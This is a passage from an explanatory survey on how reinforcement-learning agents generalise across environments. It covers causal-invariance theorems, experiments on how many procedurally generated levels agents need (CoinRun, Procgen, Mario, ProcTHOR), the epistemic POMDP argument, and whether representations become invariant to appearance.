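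The experiment shows why. Suppose the shape suggests that the digit is high, and the colour agrees. The shape alone gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, in both environments. Colour multiplies those odds by 4 in the first environment, which makes the probability of a high label 12/13, or 92%. In the second it multiplies them by 9, which makes the probability 27/28, or 96%. No single rule that uses colour can therefore give the correct probability in both.

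Without such a simple structure, the number of environments can be much larger. Arjovsky's linear theorem covers observations that are scrambled mixtures of stable and spurious variables. If each observation contains d numbers and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, the theorem requires about

d − r + d/r

environments. With 100 numbers, a representation that keeps 10 combinations needs about 100 environments, while one that keeps 90 needs about 11. The proof counts equations and unknowns. Each environment adds constraints on the representation, and with enough of them only truly invariant solutions remain. The environments must therefore differ enough that each adds something new. Two random halves of the same dataset would count as one environment.

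For nonlinear representations, the number of environments needed is about q/p, where q is the number of adjustable parameters and p the number of features. A network with a million parameters and 50 features would need 20,000 environments. Arjovsky calls this result mostly illustrative because it assumes that the environments' constraints are sufficiently independent, and there is no proof that they usually are. The result is also pessimistic because it allows spurious correlations to vary in any way. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in experiments.

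### Which variables an agent should keep

These results are about prediction, but an agent's actions also affect what happens later. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang and colleagues extended the causal approach to reinforcement learning. They make three assumptions:

1. *Block structure.* Each observation can come from only one hidden state, as in any Block MDP.
2. *Causes act forward in time.* The variables at one time step can affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next. Given the present observation, the variables at the next step are independent of each other.
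3. *Environments are interventions.* An observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the hidden state. Each environment results from a hard or soft intervention on one variable.

The interventions must also leave the reward's ancestors alone, because otherwise the hidden states would behave differently in different environments.

By their Theorem 1, an agent that keeps all the causal ancestors of the reward, and nothing else, has a representation that satisfies both conditions of bisimulation in every environment of the family. Direct causes are not enough, as CartPole illustrates. To find the reward's ancestors in that pole-balancing exercise, we trace the arrows backwards:

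- The reward's parents are the cart's position x and the pole's angle θ.
- The next x depends on the present x and the cart's velocity. The next θ depends on the present θ and the pole's angular velocity.
- The next velocities depend on these same four variables and the agent's action.

The search then stops because it has reached no new variables. The representation must contain the position, the angle and both velocities. It does not need background colour, because no chain of arrows leads from background colour to the reward.

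The proof follows the same reasoning. Two observations with the same values for all the reward's ancestors give the same reward. The set of ancestors also contains the parents of each of its members, so these values determine the probabilities of the ancestors' next values. This holds in every environment because interventions affect only variables outside the set.

Theorem 1 describes a good representation but does not guarantee that an agent will learn it. To get such a guarantee, Zhang and colleagues apply invariant causal prediction repeatedly, first to find the causes of the reward, then to find the causes of each variable it identifies. They prove that this can identify the full set of causes if rewards and dynamics are linear and the training environments contain enough interventions on the right variables. The search still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

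One test of the algorithm used a system with three variables, where x₁ and x₂ each drifted at random and x₃ copied the previous value of x₂ with some noise. Given data from three environments with different noise, the algorithm correctly kept x₁ and x₂. A linear predictor trained on these two had no generalisation error when x₃ was forced to new values. A predictor trained on all three variables gave x₃ some weight, and its error could grow without limit.

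For camera images, a neural network separates what the environments share from what is specific to each. A classifier tries to identify the environment from the shared part, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The linear proof does not cover this network, but it did better than ordinary training in several small experiments. In one, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole, and its observation included an extra number, which was one of the true state variables multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The network had a much smaller generalisation gap than an agent trained in the usual way on both training environments together. In this experiment, two variations were therefore enough for a method that looked for invariance but too few for ordinary training.

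### How far a learned model can be wrong

A learned representation is rarely perfect, so Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect one. Suppose the agent has learned a model T that predicts the next representation from the present one. In the training environment M its average error is below δ. In a new environment M′ with the same underlying structure, Theorem 2 gives

E ‖T(φ(x)) − φ(T_M′(x))‖ ≤ δ + 2L·W₁(π_φ(M), π_φ(M′))

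The left side is the average distance between the predicted next representation and the actual one. On the right, π_φ(M) and π_φ(M′) are the distributions of representations the agent encounters in the two environments. The Wasserstein distance W₁ between them is the least average distance that probability must move to turn the first into the second. L limits how fast the dynamics can change as the representation changes.

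If repainting the walls leaves every representation unchanged, and the mouse visits each square as often as before, W₁ is zero and the model works as well as it did. If δ is 0.02, L is 2 and repainting moves the representations by 0.05 on average, the bound rises to 0.02 + 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.22. Zhang and colleagues concede that the theorem's requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

Theorem 3 turns such errors into errors about expected return. If the learned model is wrong about rewards by at most J_R and about the next representation by at most J_D, its estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most

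(J_R + γL·J_D) / (1 − γ)

With L = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.19 for γ = 0.9 and 1.99 for γ = 0.99. The second value is uninformative because the mouse can earn at most 1.

Theorem 3 is also part of the paper's argument that a few environments can suffice. Standard bounds treat each environment as one random draw from a population, so the guarantee tightens only with more environments, however long the agent spends in each. In a Block MDP, the environments share their dynamics and rewards, so every step in any of them is evidence about the same model. Ten environments with 10,000 steps each then count as 100,000 samples instead of ten. Under the causal argument, one well-chosen environment can also rule out every predictor that uses a particular cue, as the second set of coloured digits does.

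However, this reasoning has a gap. J_R and J_D are the worst errors over all possible observations, including those from environments the agent has never seen. More samples from two environments can't limit the errors in a third unless the representation already ignores whatever is new there. The guarantee therefore still depends on training environments that vary the right features.

### Where the guarantees break down

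In the simplest failure, which Zhang and colleagues consider, a variable has the same value in every training environment, like a lamp that is always on. Representations with and without the lamp both meet every condition of bisimulation in training, so the data provide no basis for preferring either. If the lamp flickers in a new environment, the representation that includes it may no longer work. This is the formal counterpart of Jakobi's problem with implementation aspects that the designer overlooks.

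Environments can also differ so much that their observations have nothing in common. Suppose the agent sees one maze in colour photographs, another in infrared images and a third as a line drawing. The block structure still holds, since each picture shows only one state, but Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become arbitrarily difficult. Learning to decode two kinds of picture may not help the agent decode the third. Arjovsky suspects that robotics has this problem even with randomisation, because simulated images may never overlap with real ones. Transfer then relies on further structure, such as a policy that changes only slightly when its input does.

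Finally, the observations may not reveal the state, as when some levels swap the colours of walls and floors. For such cases Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average error in estimating the value of states:

δ · (H(V|X) − 1) / log₂|V|

In this formula, δ is the smallest difference between two state values, |V| is the number of distinct values, and H(V|X) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the value after seeing the observation. Suppose there are 16 values and a typical observation leaves four equally likely candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The error is then at least δ × (2 − 1)/4, or a quarter of δ. Training cannot remove this error, but an agent with a memory might work out the state from earlier observations.

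### Environments that share only some of their dynamics

A Block MDP requires identical dynamics in every environment. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues relax this requirement in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (2022). They consider an infinite family of environments that share some causal relationships and differ in others, as planets have the same laws of motion but different gravity. Their algorithm learns the shared part from a finite number of environments and uses it to plan in a new one without any practice there.

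The state and action consist of separate features, and a causal graph shows which present features affect which next ones. Two assumptions specify what the training environments must cover:

- *Causal diversity:* any causal link that appears in all the training environments also appears in every environment of the family.
- *Evenness:* the influences that are specific to each environment cancel out on average over the training environments.

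If an icy floor pushes the mouse to the left in every training maze, the mazes are not varied enough, and the learner will treat the push as a general law. If the floor pushes left in three mazes and right in one, the learner can detect that the direction varies, but its average model will still be biased to the left.

Mutti and colleagues also assume that each feature has only a few causes, and that the shared model differs from the true dynamics of any environment by at most λ. The number of samples their algorithm needs then grows only polynomially with the number of features and the episode length H. For an ordinary MDP with S states and A actions, the algorithm's plan falls short of the best possible return by at most ε + 2λSAH³ with high probability. More samples reduce ε but not the second term, which comes from the differences between environments.

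With 40 states, four actions, episodes of ten steps and λ = 0.01, that term is 3,200, although the highest possible return is 10. The bound is informative only when λ is below about 0.00003, so the environments must be almost identical. The actual error may be much smaller than this worst case.

In a numerical test, each environment was an imaginary person whose weight and academic performance depended on sleep, exercise, study, diet and caffeine. The algorithm recovered the shared causal graph exactly from three people. The error in its estimated probabilities levelled off at 0.05 instead of reaching zero, which the researchers attribute to a slight violation of evenness. The algorithm still estimated the best achievable return for a new person with a small error.

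### Similar environments can still be hard

It seems natural that agents should generalise easily between environments that are nearly the same. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, proved that this is not always so. They define a condition called Weak Proximity, which has three parts:

- For every state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most a small amount ξ_r.
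- The probabilities of the next state differ by at most a small amount ξ_tr.
- A single policy is close to optimal in every environment when the agent begins at the usual starting state.

Even so, in the worst case no algorithm can find a good shared policy using a number of queries polynomial in the number of actions, the length of an episode and the dimension of the state description. This holds even if each environment is easy to solve on its own and the learner can test any action in any state without first having to reach it. The same limit applies to learning a representation for use in several environments, even when a suitable one exists.

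Strong Proximity changes the last part of the condition by requiring the shared policy to be close to optimal from every state, not only from the start. Two mazes with the same best route from the entrance could satisfy Weak Proximity but not Strong Proximity if they require different moves after a wrong turn. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that generalises efficiently when environments satisfy Strong Proximity and share deterministic dynamics.

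This result does not rule out success with randomised wall colours. If only the colours change and the agent knows the underlying state, all the environments are the same MDP, and that MDP's optimal policy is optimal from every state. The result matters more when rewards or dynamics vary. It shows that a guarantee requires both small differences between levels and the same optimal actions in every level after a mistake.

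### Does robustness require a causal model?

The theorems so far assume properties of the environments and show what an agent can learn. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead assumed that an agent already copes with a wide range of changes. They proved that such an agent must have learned enough for its choices to reveal an approximate causal model of its environment, covering all the variables that affect its success.

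The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a mouse must choose one arm of a maze before it can see the cheese, which is in the left arm with an unknown probability q. We tell the mouse that we will move the cheese to the right arm with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is now on the left with probability (1 − p)q, so an optimal mouse switches to the right arm when this falls below ½. If it switches at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.8. Repeating this with other interventions reveals the rest of the model. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the agent's regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible return.

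The theorem requires good performance under every mixture of a large class of interventions, which includes changes to any variable in the environment. Randomising wall colour covers only a tiny part of this class. The best policy must also differ between some environments, and the agent must adapt its policy to each change. Standard domain randomisation often trains one policy to work in every environment and gives it no information about what has changed. The theorem covers only decisions that affect the agent's reward directly, so it excludes ordinary MDPs, where an action also changes the state.

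Later work has removed some of these limits. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment. The 2026 paper studies what agents' memory must contain when they have to infer their situation from experience.

Other recent theorems are about new goals in a fixed environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from good average performance instead of a worst-case guarantee. The estimate of the agent's model becomes more accurate as the goals require more steps, but an agent may achieve one-step goals without an accurate model. These results suggest that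 demanding tasks force an agent to learn useful structure, but they do not show that it discards anything else, such as the colour of a maze's walls.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) studies empowerment, a training objective that favours influence over future states and needs no reward from the designer. Under certain conditions, the resulting representation leaves out features that have no bearing on what the agent can control. Such features may still matter for reward. For example, a self-driving car can't control a traffic light but needs to see it.

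### Ordinary training and new layouts

Most agents that train on random levels simply maximise average return, without using IRM or searching for causes. According to Arjovsky, ordinary training is enough in a prediction problem if the right answer for a given input is the same in every environment, the environments share the same range of inputs, and the learner has unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The learner will then learn the right answer for every input, so a spurious cue does no harm.

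Full randomisation of wall colour can nearly meet the first two conditions, because the picture still shows where the cheese is and every colour can appear with every layout. But data are always limited, and large networks can usually fit them in many ways. Arjovsky argues that standard training tends to find the simplest fit, which may rely on a spurious cue. For example, grass is easier to recognise than the shape of a cow, so a network may identify cows by the grass around them. The theory therefore supports randomisation most clearly when it leaves the cue with no predictive value. It gives no general number of levels after which a network must ignore the cue.

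Random layouts are further from the theorems' assumptions. A wall's position is an ancestor of the reward, so Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues does not allow interventions that move the wall. If we treat the layout as part of the hidden state, all possible mazes form one large Block MDP, but a new maze then consists entirely of states that the agent has never visited. The representations of these states should differ from those in training, so the distance W₁ in Theorem 2 may be large even if the agent ignores colour perfectly. Bounds based on the level information I(Z;L) apply to random layouts, but they limit the generalisation gap and do not prove that a representation is invariant. Randomised physics needs its own guarantees because the agent usually cannot see what has changed.

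## How many variations must an agent see?

No general theory predicts how many levels an agent must train on before it generalises, so researchers have estimated the number by experiment. They train the same kind of agent on different numbers of levels and compare the results on levels that no agent has seen. The number needed ranges from a few thousand for a simple game to about 100,000 for mazes, and it depends on the network as well as the game.

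### CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent controls a character that starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A random seed determines each level, including its length, height and number of obstacles.

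Eight agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth had an unlimited supply and played about two million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. They also compared two convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN is larger. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent solved.

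| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Larger network, training | Larger network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but only two thirds of the new ones, so the larger network had no advantage. With 4,000 training levels, the larger network had almost no generalisation gap, while the small network's was still 12 points. The small network's gap shrank to less than 2 points at 16,000 levels, partly because its training score had fallen. Even then, it solved fewer new levels than the larger network trained on only 2,000.

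A second game, set in mazes, required far more levels. The agent saw only the 9 × 9 squares around it and had to find the goal in mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000, it solved 99% and 87%, and the gap between training and new mazes disappeared only at 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that generalisation is harder in this game because the agent has to remember where it has been.

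### Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to Procgen's 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, training each agent for 200 million steps on a set of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Testing the full range of set sizes takes a lot of compute, so the researchers recommended a standard test with 500 levels, close to the point where generalisation begins, and an easy setting with 200.

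In many of the games, scores on the training levels rose once the training set was large enough. This is unusual, because in tasks such as image classification a larger training set is normally harder to fit. One example from the 2018 experiments is a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level. The average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores to an implicit curriculum, in which an agent trained on many levels of varying difficulty can learn skills on the easy ones that help it with the hard ones.

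They also tested what happens when levels always come in the same order. The agent began each episode on level one and moved on only when it completed a level. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that it had learned almost nothing that generalised.

Network size also mattered in Procgen. For agents trained on 500 levels, doubling or quadrupling the number of channels (pattern detectors) in each layer of IMPALA-CNN improved generalisation. Nature-CNN, which had done reasonably well in CoinRun, almost completely failed to train on Procgen.

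### Where Procgen stands now

Recent work mostly keeps the number of levels fixed and tries to improve what agents learn from them. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the 200 easy levels, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 hard ones. The latter adds a training penalty that favours simpler functions. The penalty raised final performance in three of the four games tested and sped up learning in the fourth.

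Changes to the network have also helped. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the agent several consecutive frames at once, used convolutions that span time as well as space, and added more pattern detectors to each layer. These changes reduced the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a normalised score of 1, from 0.58 to 0.36. That matched or beat the best methods of the time, but the remaining gap was still large.

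Training on 200 levels helps agents far more in some games than in others, which averages across games don't show. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure*, compared trained agents with an agent that pressed buttons at random in the same levels. In Heist, where the player collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem worth 10 points, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 in their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. In new levels the trained agents scored 3.00 and random play 3.15, so none of their advantage had transferred. In StarPilot, a shooting game, agents trained for the same number of steps scored about 30 in training levels and about 2 points less in new ones, where random play scored 1.67.

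Keshari's training runs were fairly small and used a single algorithm, but the Heist result does not seem specific to those runs. The original Procgen agents also ended training at about 2 points on new Heist levels in the easy setting.

### Fifty thousand Mario levels

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents to play *Super Mario Bros.* on sets of 100 to 50,000 generated levels. Every agent earned reward for advancing and for finishing. The "runner" earned nothing else, the "killer" also earned a bonus for defeating enemies, and the "collector" earned one for picking up coins and power-ups. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unseen levels that each agent won at least once in ten attempts, so success on a single attempt would be lower.

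| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

The researchers estimate that a tenfold increase in levels multiplied the runner's odds of winning by 3.7, enough to raise a 50% chance to 79%. But in the last row, the runner levelled off, the killer got worse and the collector kept improving. Arimura and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no universal saturation point. The number of levels needed can differ within the same game, depending on what the agent has learned to do.

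### Ten thousand houses

In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in realistic 3D houses. Their generator creates a floor plan from one of 16 specifications, such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room. It then adds doors, lighting, wall and floor materials, and furniture from a library of 1,633 objects. A simulated robot with a camera has to find an object of a given type, such as a television.

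The researchers trained robots on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 houses and stopped training each one when it succeeded in 80% of training episodes. The robots had therefore seen different numbers of houses but performed equally well in them. The table gives their success rates in four sets of other environments, without further training.

| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR (houses by artists) | RoboTHOR (rooms with wall panels) | AI2-iTHOR (single rooms by artists) | HM3D (scans of real houses) |
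|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 42.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 53.0% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 9.7% |

In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, every tenfold increase in the number of generated training houses improved performance by more than 10 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off. In scans of real houses, agents trained on 10,000 generated houses did no better than agents trained on 100.

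### Why a limited set of levels hides part of the task

A small set of levels leaves an agent uncertain about things that a larger set might settle. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty changes which policy is best. Their example is a robot zookeeper looking for the otters. In any zoo, it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. With enough practice, the robot can read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But if it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

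The map contains the whole answer, so by the usual definition the task is fully observed. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to read a new map. The formal argument has five steps:

1. After training on a limited set of levels, the agent's experience D is consistent with many possible environments. They agree about the training levels but differ about new ones. Each candidate environment M has a probability P(M | D).
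2. One candidate is the real environment, but the agent cannot see which. Its full situation is the pair (M, s), of which it observes only the state s.
3. This makes the problem a POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call it the *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part is something the agent does not know about its environment.
4. If the probabilities in step 1 are right, a policy's expected return in the real environment is its average return over the candidates: J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].
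5. The best policy in a POMDP generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory is often random. Ordinary training looks for a policy that is best in the training levels, where nothing is hidden, so it has no reason to find either.

In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and lost one point for each wrong guess. The episode continued with the same picture until the agent was right or had made 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures, a standard agent always gave the same answer for a given picture, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. An agent that tried the other answers in turn after a mistake did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

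To see how large the difference can be, suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has an 80% chance of showing a shirt and a 20% chance of showing a coat. An agent without memory that names the right item with probability q makes (1 − q)/q wrong guesses on average, if we ignore the time limit, which matters only for an agent that never changes its answer.

| Strategy | Wrong guesses if it is a shirt | Wrong guesses if it is a coat | Average |
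|---|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| "Shirt" half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" 80% of the time | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" two thirds of the time | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent with memory should try the most likely answer first and then the next most likely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent without memory should choose each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct, here √0.8 : √0.2, or 2 to 1. If the episode ended after a single guess, "shirt" would be the best answer every time, as in ordinary image classification. Varying the guesses helps when the episode continues after a mistake, because an agent that always gave the same wrong answer would repeat it until the episode ended.

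Even a policy that is optimal in nearly every candidate environment can do badly. For example, a button might earn 1 point per press in 99% of the candidates and lose 199 in the other 1%. Always pressing it is optimal with 99% probability, but the average result is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1 point per press. An agent that presses it at random half the time loses half as much overall.

The argument also implies that an invariant representation is not always enough for transfer. Ignoring wall colour removes one source of uncertainty, but an agent that is still unsure how to handle a new layout needs a policy that recovers from mistakes.

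Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher in new levels than a standard agent in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In the Maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard agent's score in new levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP's score did not.

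Other experiments fit this account without proving it. In CoinRun with 500 levels, making the agent's actions more random during training improved generalisation more than the standard remedies for overfitting. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari found that the same trained agents scored 5.93 in new levels when they drew their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Purely random play scored 1.17. A possible reason is that an agent that always takes the most probable action keeps repeating a failing move, while one that acts randomly eventually tries something else and escapes, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding randomness indiscriminately can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent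 is in each situation.

### What more variation costs

If total training stays the same, adding levels leaves less practice time for each one. This may be why the killer agent in Mario got worse. With 50,000 levels it visited each a fifth as often as with 10,000, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is risky enough to need more practice than running or collecting. The extra training needed can be large. In the CoinRun version with several coins, agents with unlimited levels kept improving for about 6 billion steps, more than 20 times the number used in the basic CoinRun experiment.

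Agents also need larger networks to learn from more variations. The small CoinRun network could fit 100 levels almost perfectly, but when trained on thousands it solved only about 90% of them, while the larger network stayed near 98%. In such cases, adding levels still narrows the gap between training and test performance, but the network's size limits how well the agent can perform.

Too little variation can make learning harder as well. In a Procgen experiment, eight standard agents each trained on a single difficult level from a different game. All eight scored zero after 200 million steps because they almost never found a reward to learn from. A varied set includes easier levels where agents would find rewards.

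One network trained on Heist had only five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, to make its inner workings easier to study. It did not learn a successful policy from the standard 200 to 500 levels, although a full-sized network can learn to play a limited set. With a new level in practically every episode, the small network averaged 9.99 out of 10. Keshari's larger networks, trained on 200 levels, did no better than chance in new ones. However, the small network trained for about 800 million steps, 32 times as long as Keshari's, so the number of levels may not explain the whole difference.

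### The number of levels and their range

The number of levels the designer draws is easy to confuse with the range of levels the generator can produce. Drawing more levels makes the agent more likely to encounter rare ones. If one maze in 10,000 contains a certain kind of dead end, a set of 200 mazes has a 98% chance of containing none, while a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance. But drawing more mazes will not add that dead end if the generator cannot produce it.

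The same is true of appearance. With eight equally likely wall colours, 20 draws miss any particular colour about 7% of the time, and 100 draws almost never do. But if a ninth colour isn't on the generator's list, the agent won't see it even in a million draws. In Ghosh and colleagues' terms, more levels can rule out candidate environments that differ within the generator's range, but not those that differ only outside it. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so even two million levels can't establish whether the agent is looking for the coin or for the end of the level.

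Results on scanned houses suggest that the kind of variation can matter more than the amount. The main ProcTHOR robot, trained on 10,000 generated houses, found its target in only 9% of episodes in a benchmark's scanned houses. After further training on scanned houses from that benchmark, it succeeded in 53%. Deitke and colleagues note that scans can look quite different from synthetic houses. The extra training may explain part of the improvement, but increasing the number of generated houses a thousandfold had raised success by only about 8 percentage points.

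*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the extreme case in which an agent trains in one clean environment and meets new colours or backgrounds only in the test. The paper concludes that the generalisation gap depends most on how far these distractions shift the agent's representation. Training for more episodes in the clean environment would not expose the agent to these distractions.

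The choice of generator also matters for layouts. The CoinRun paper cites an earlier finding that agents' success in human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels.

Experiments that only add levels cannot fully separate the effect of more levels from the effect of more varied levels, because a larger sample also covers more of what the generator can produce. Ten thousand Mario levels probably contain combinations of gaps and enemies that 100 do not, so the improvement could come from the larger number of levels or from the new combinations. Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the number of levels without measuring their diversity, and plan to measure it in future work.

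## Do the agent's internal representations become invariant?

An agent can behave identically in red and blue rooms even if its internal representation is not invariant to their colour. Suppose the mouse's network represents its position with four numbers. When the walls are red, the first two numbers hold the column and row and the others are zero, so square C3 becomes (3, 3, 0, 0). When the walls are blue, the last two numbers hold the position, so the same square becomes (0, 0, 3, 3). If the next layer adds the first number to the third and the second to the fourth, it gets (3, 3) in both cases, and the mouse makes the same move.

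In a network without memory, the later layers receive only the representation, so the agent's behaviour cannot change unless its representation does. A test of behaviour can therefore show that the representation depends on appearance, but it cannot rule this out, because the representation might change without affecting behaviour. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained eight kinds of agent to find objects in simulated houses, then changed only the materials of the walls, floors and ceilings. Average success fell from 94% to 66%, so the new surfaces must have changed the agents' representations.

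If a network keeps separate codes for different appearances, it has to learn the same skill once for each code, and codes for red and blue rooms may not help in a green one. An agent can also use leftover information about appearance as a shortcut. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained robot policies on two groups of tasks, one filmed only from the left and the other only from the right. When they swapped the camera views, an ordinary policy never completed the task it was told to do, and often performed a task from the group originally filmed from that side.

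### How far can a change of appearance move the return?

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, measured a policy's sensitivity to appearance with a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. They take two pictures x₁ and x₂ of the same state, such as one maze with pale walls and then with dark ones, and compare the action probabilities:

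K = the largest value of TV(π(·|x₁), π(·|x₂)) / |x₁ − x₂|

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the mouse moves right with probability 0.80 and up with probability 0.20 in the pale maze, and with probabilities 0.79 and 0.21 in the dark one, TV is 0.01. K is the largest ratio over all states and all pairs of appearances, so it is zero only if appearance never affects the mouse's choices.

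Small differences add up during an episode, because a different move leads to a different square. If the two pictures of a state are never further apart than d, each step adds at most K·d to the difference between the two runs. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the expected returns J₁ and J₂ under the two appearances satisfy

|J₁ − J₂| ≤ 2·r_max·K·d / (1 − γ)²

With K·d = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, the returns can differ by at most 2, and the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which is twice the highest possible return, so any two returns would satisfy it. The bound is informative only if K is very small or the agent discounts future rewards heavily.

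K describes actions, so a network with separate codes for red and blue can have a K of zero. But making the features similar is one way to make K small, and Slaoui and colleagues used this in a training method that serves as a comparison for ordinary randomisation. Their "regularised" agent acts in only one version of the environment. For each picture x it also receives a recoloured copy x̃ of the same state, and training minimises

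ordinary training loss + λ · average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²

Here φ(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The randomised agent has no such penalty, so only the reward encourages it to produce similar features.

### Two paths to the same goal

A small experiment by Slaoui and colleagues shows how weak that incentive can be. An agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid from the bottom left corner to a goal while avoiding a fire, and two paths are equally good. The agent observes its position and an extra number, either +5 or −5, that has no effect.

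Agents trained with both values of the irrelevant number solved the task easily, but took the same path for both values in only 86% of cases. Regularised agents took the same path every time.

In the two-armed maze, an agent that followed the wall marker after randomisation lost reward, but in this grid an agent loses nothing by using the extra number to choose between two optimal paths. So although randomisation makes the number useless for earning reward, training does not push the agent to ignore it.

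### Coloured backgrounds

Slaoui and colleagues then tested pole balancing in CartPole, with pictures as input and a background whose colour could change. Colours consist of red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, so all possible colours form a cube. One set of backgrounds covered an eighth of this cube and another covered half of it. The researchers compared three kinds of agent, with the same settings, the same number of training steps and ten runs each:

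- The normal agent saw only a white background.
- The randomised agent saw a new background colour in each episode.
- The regularised agent acted on a white background, with the feature penalty applied to recoloured copies.

On the smaller set of colours, the randomised agent learned more slowly than the other two. On the larger set it also ended with a lower score, while the regularised agent learned about as fast as before. The randomised agent's score varied widely across backgrounds, even for colours within its training range.

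The researchers recorded an episode on a white background, recoloured its frames and compared the features in the last hidden layer. They plotted these with t-SNE, which arranges long lists of numbers on a flat map so that similar lists lie close together. The randomised agent's features for pink and green backgrounds formed separate groups, although the pole and cart were in the same positions. The regularised agent's features for the two colours overlapped.

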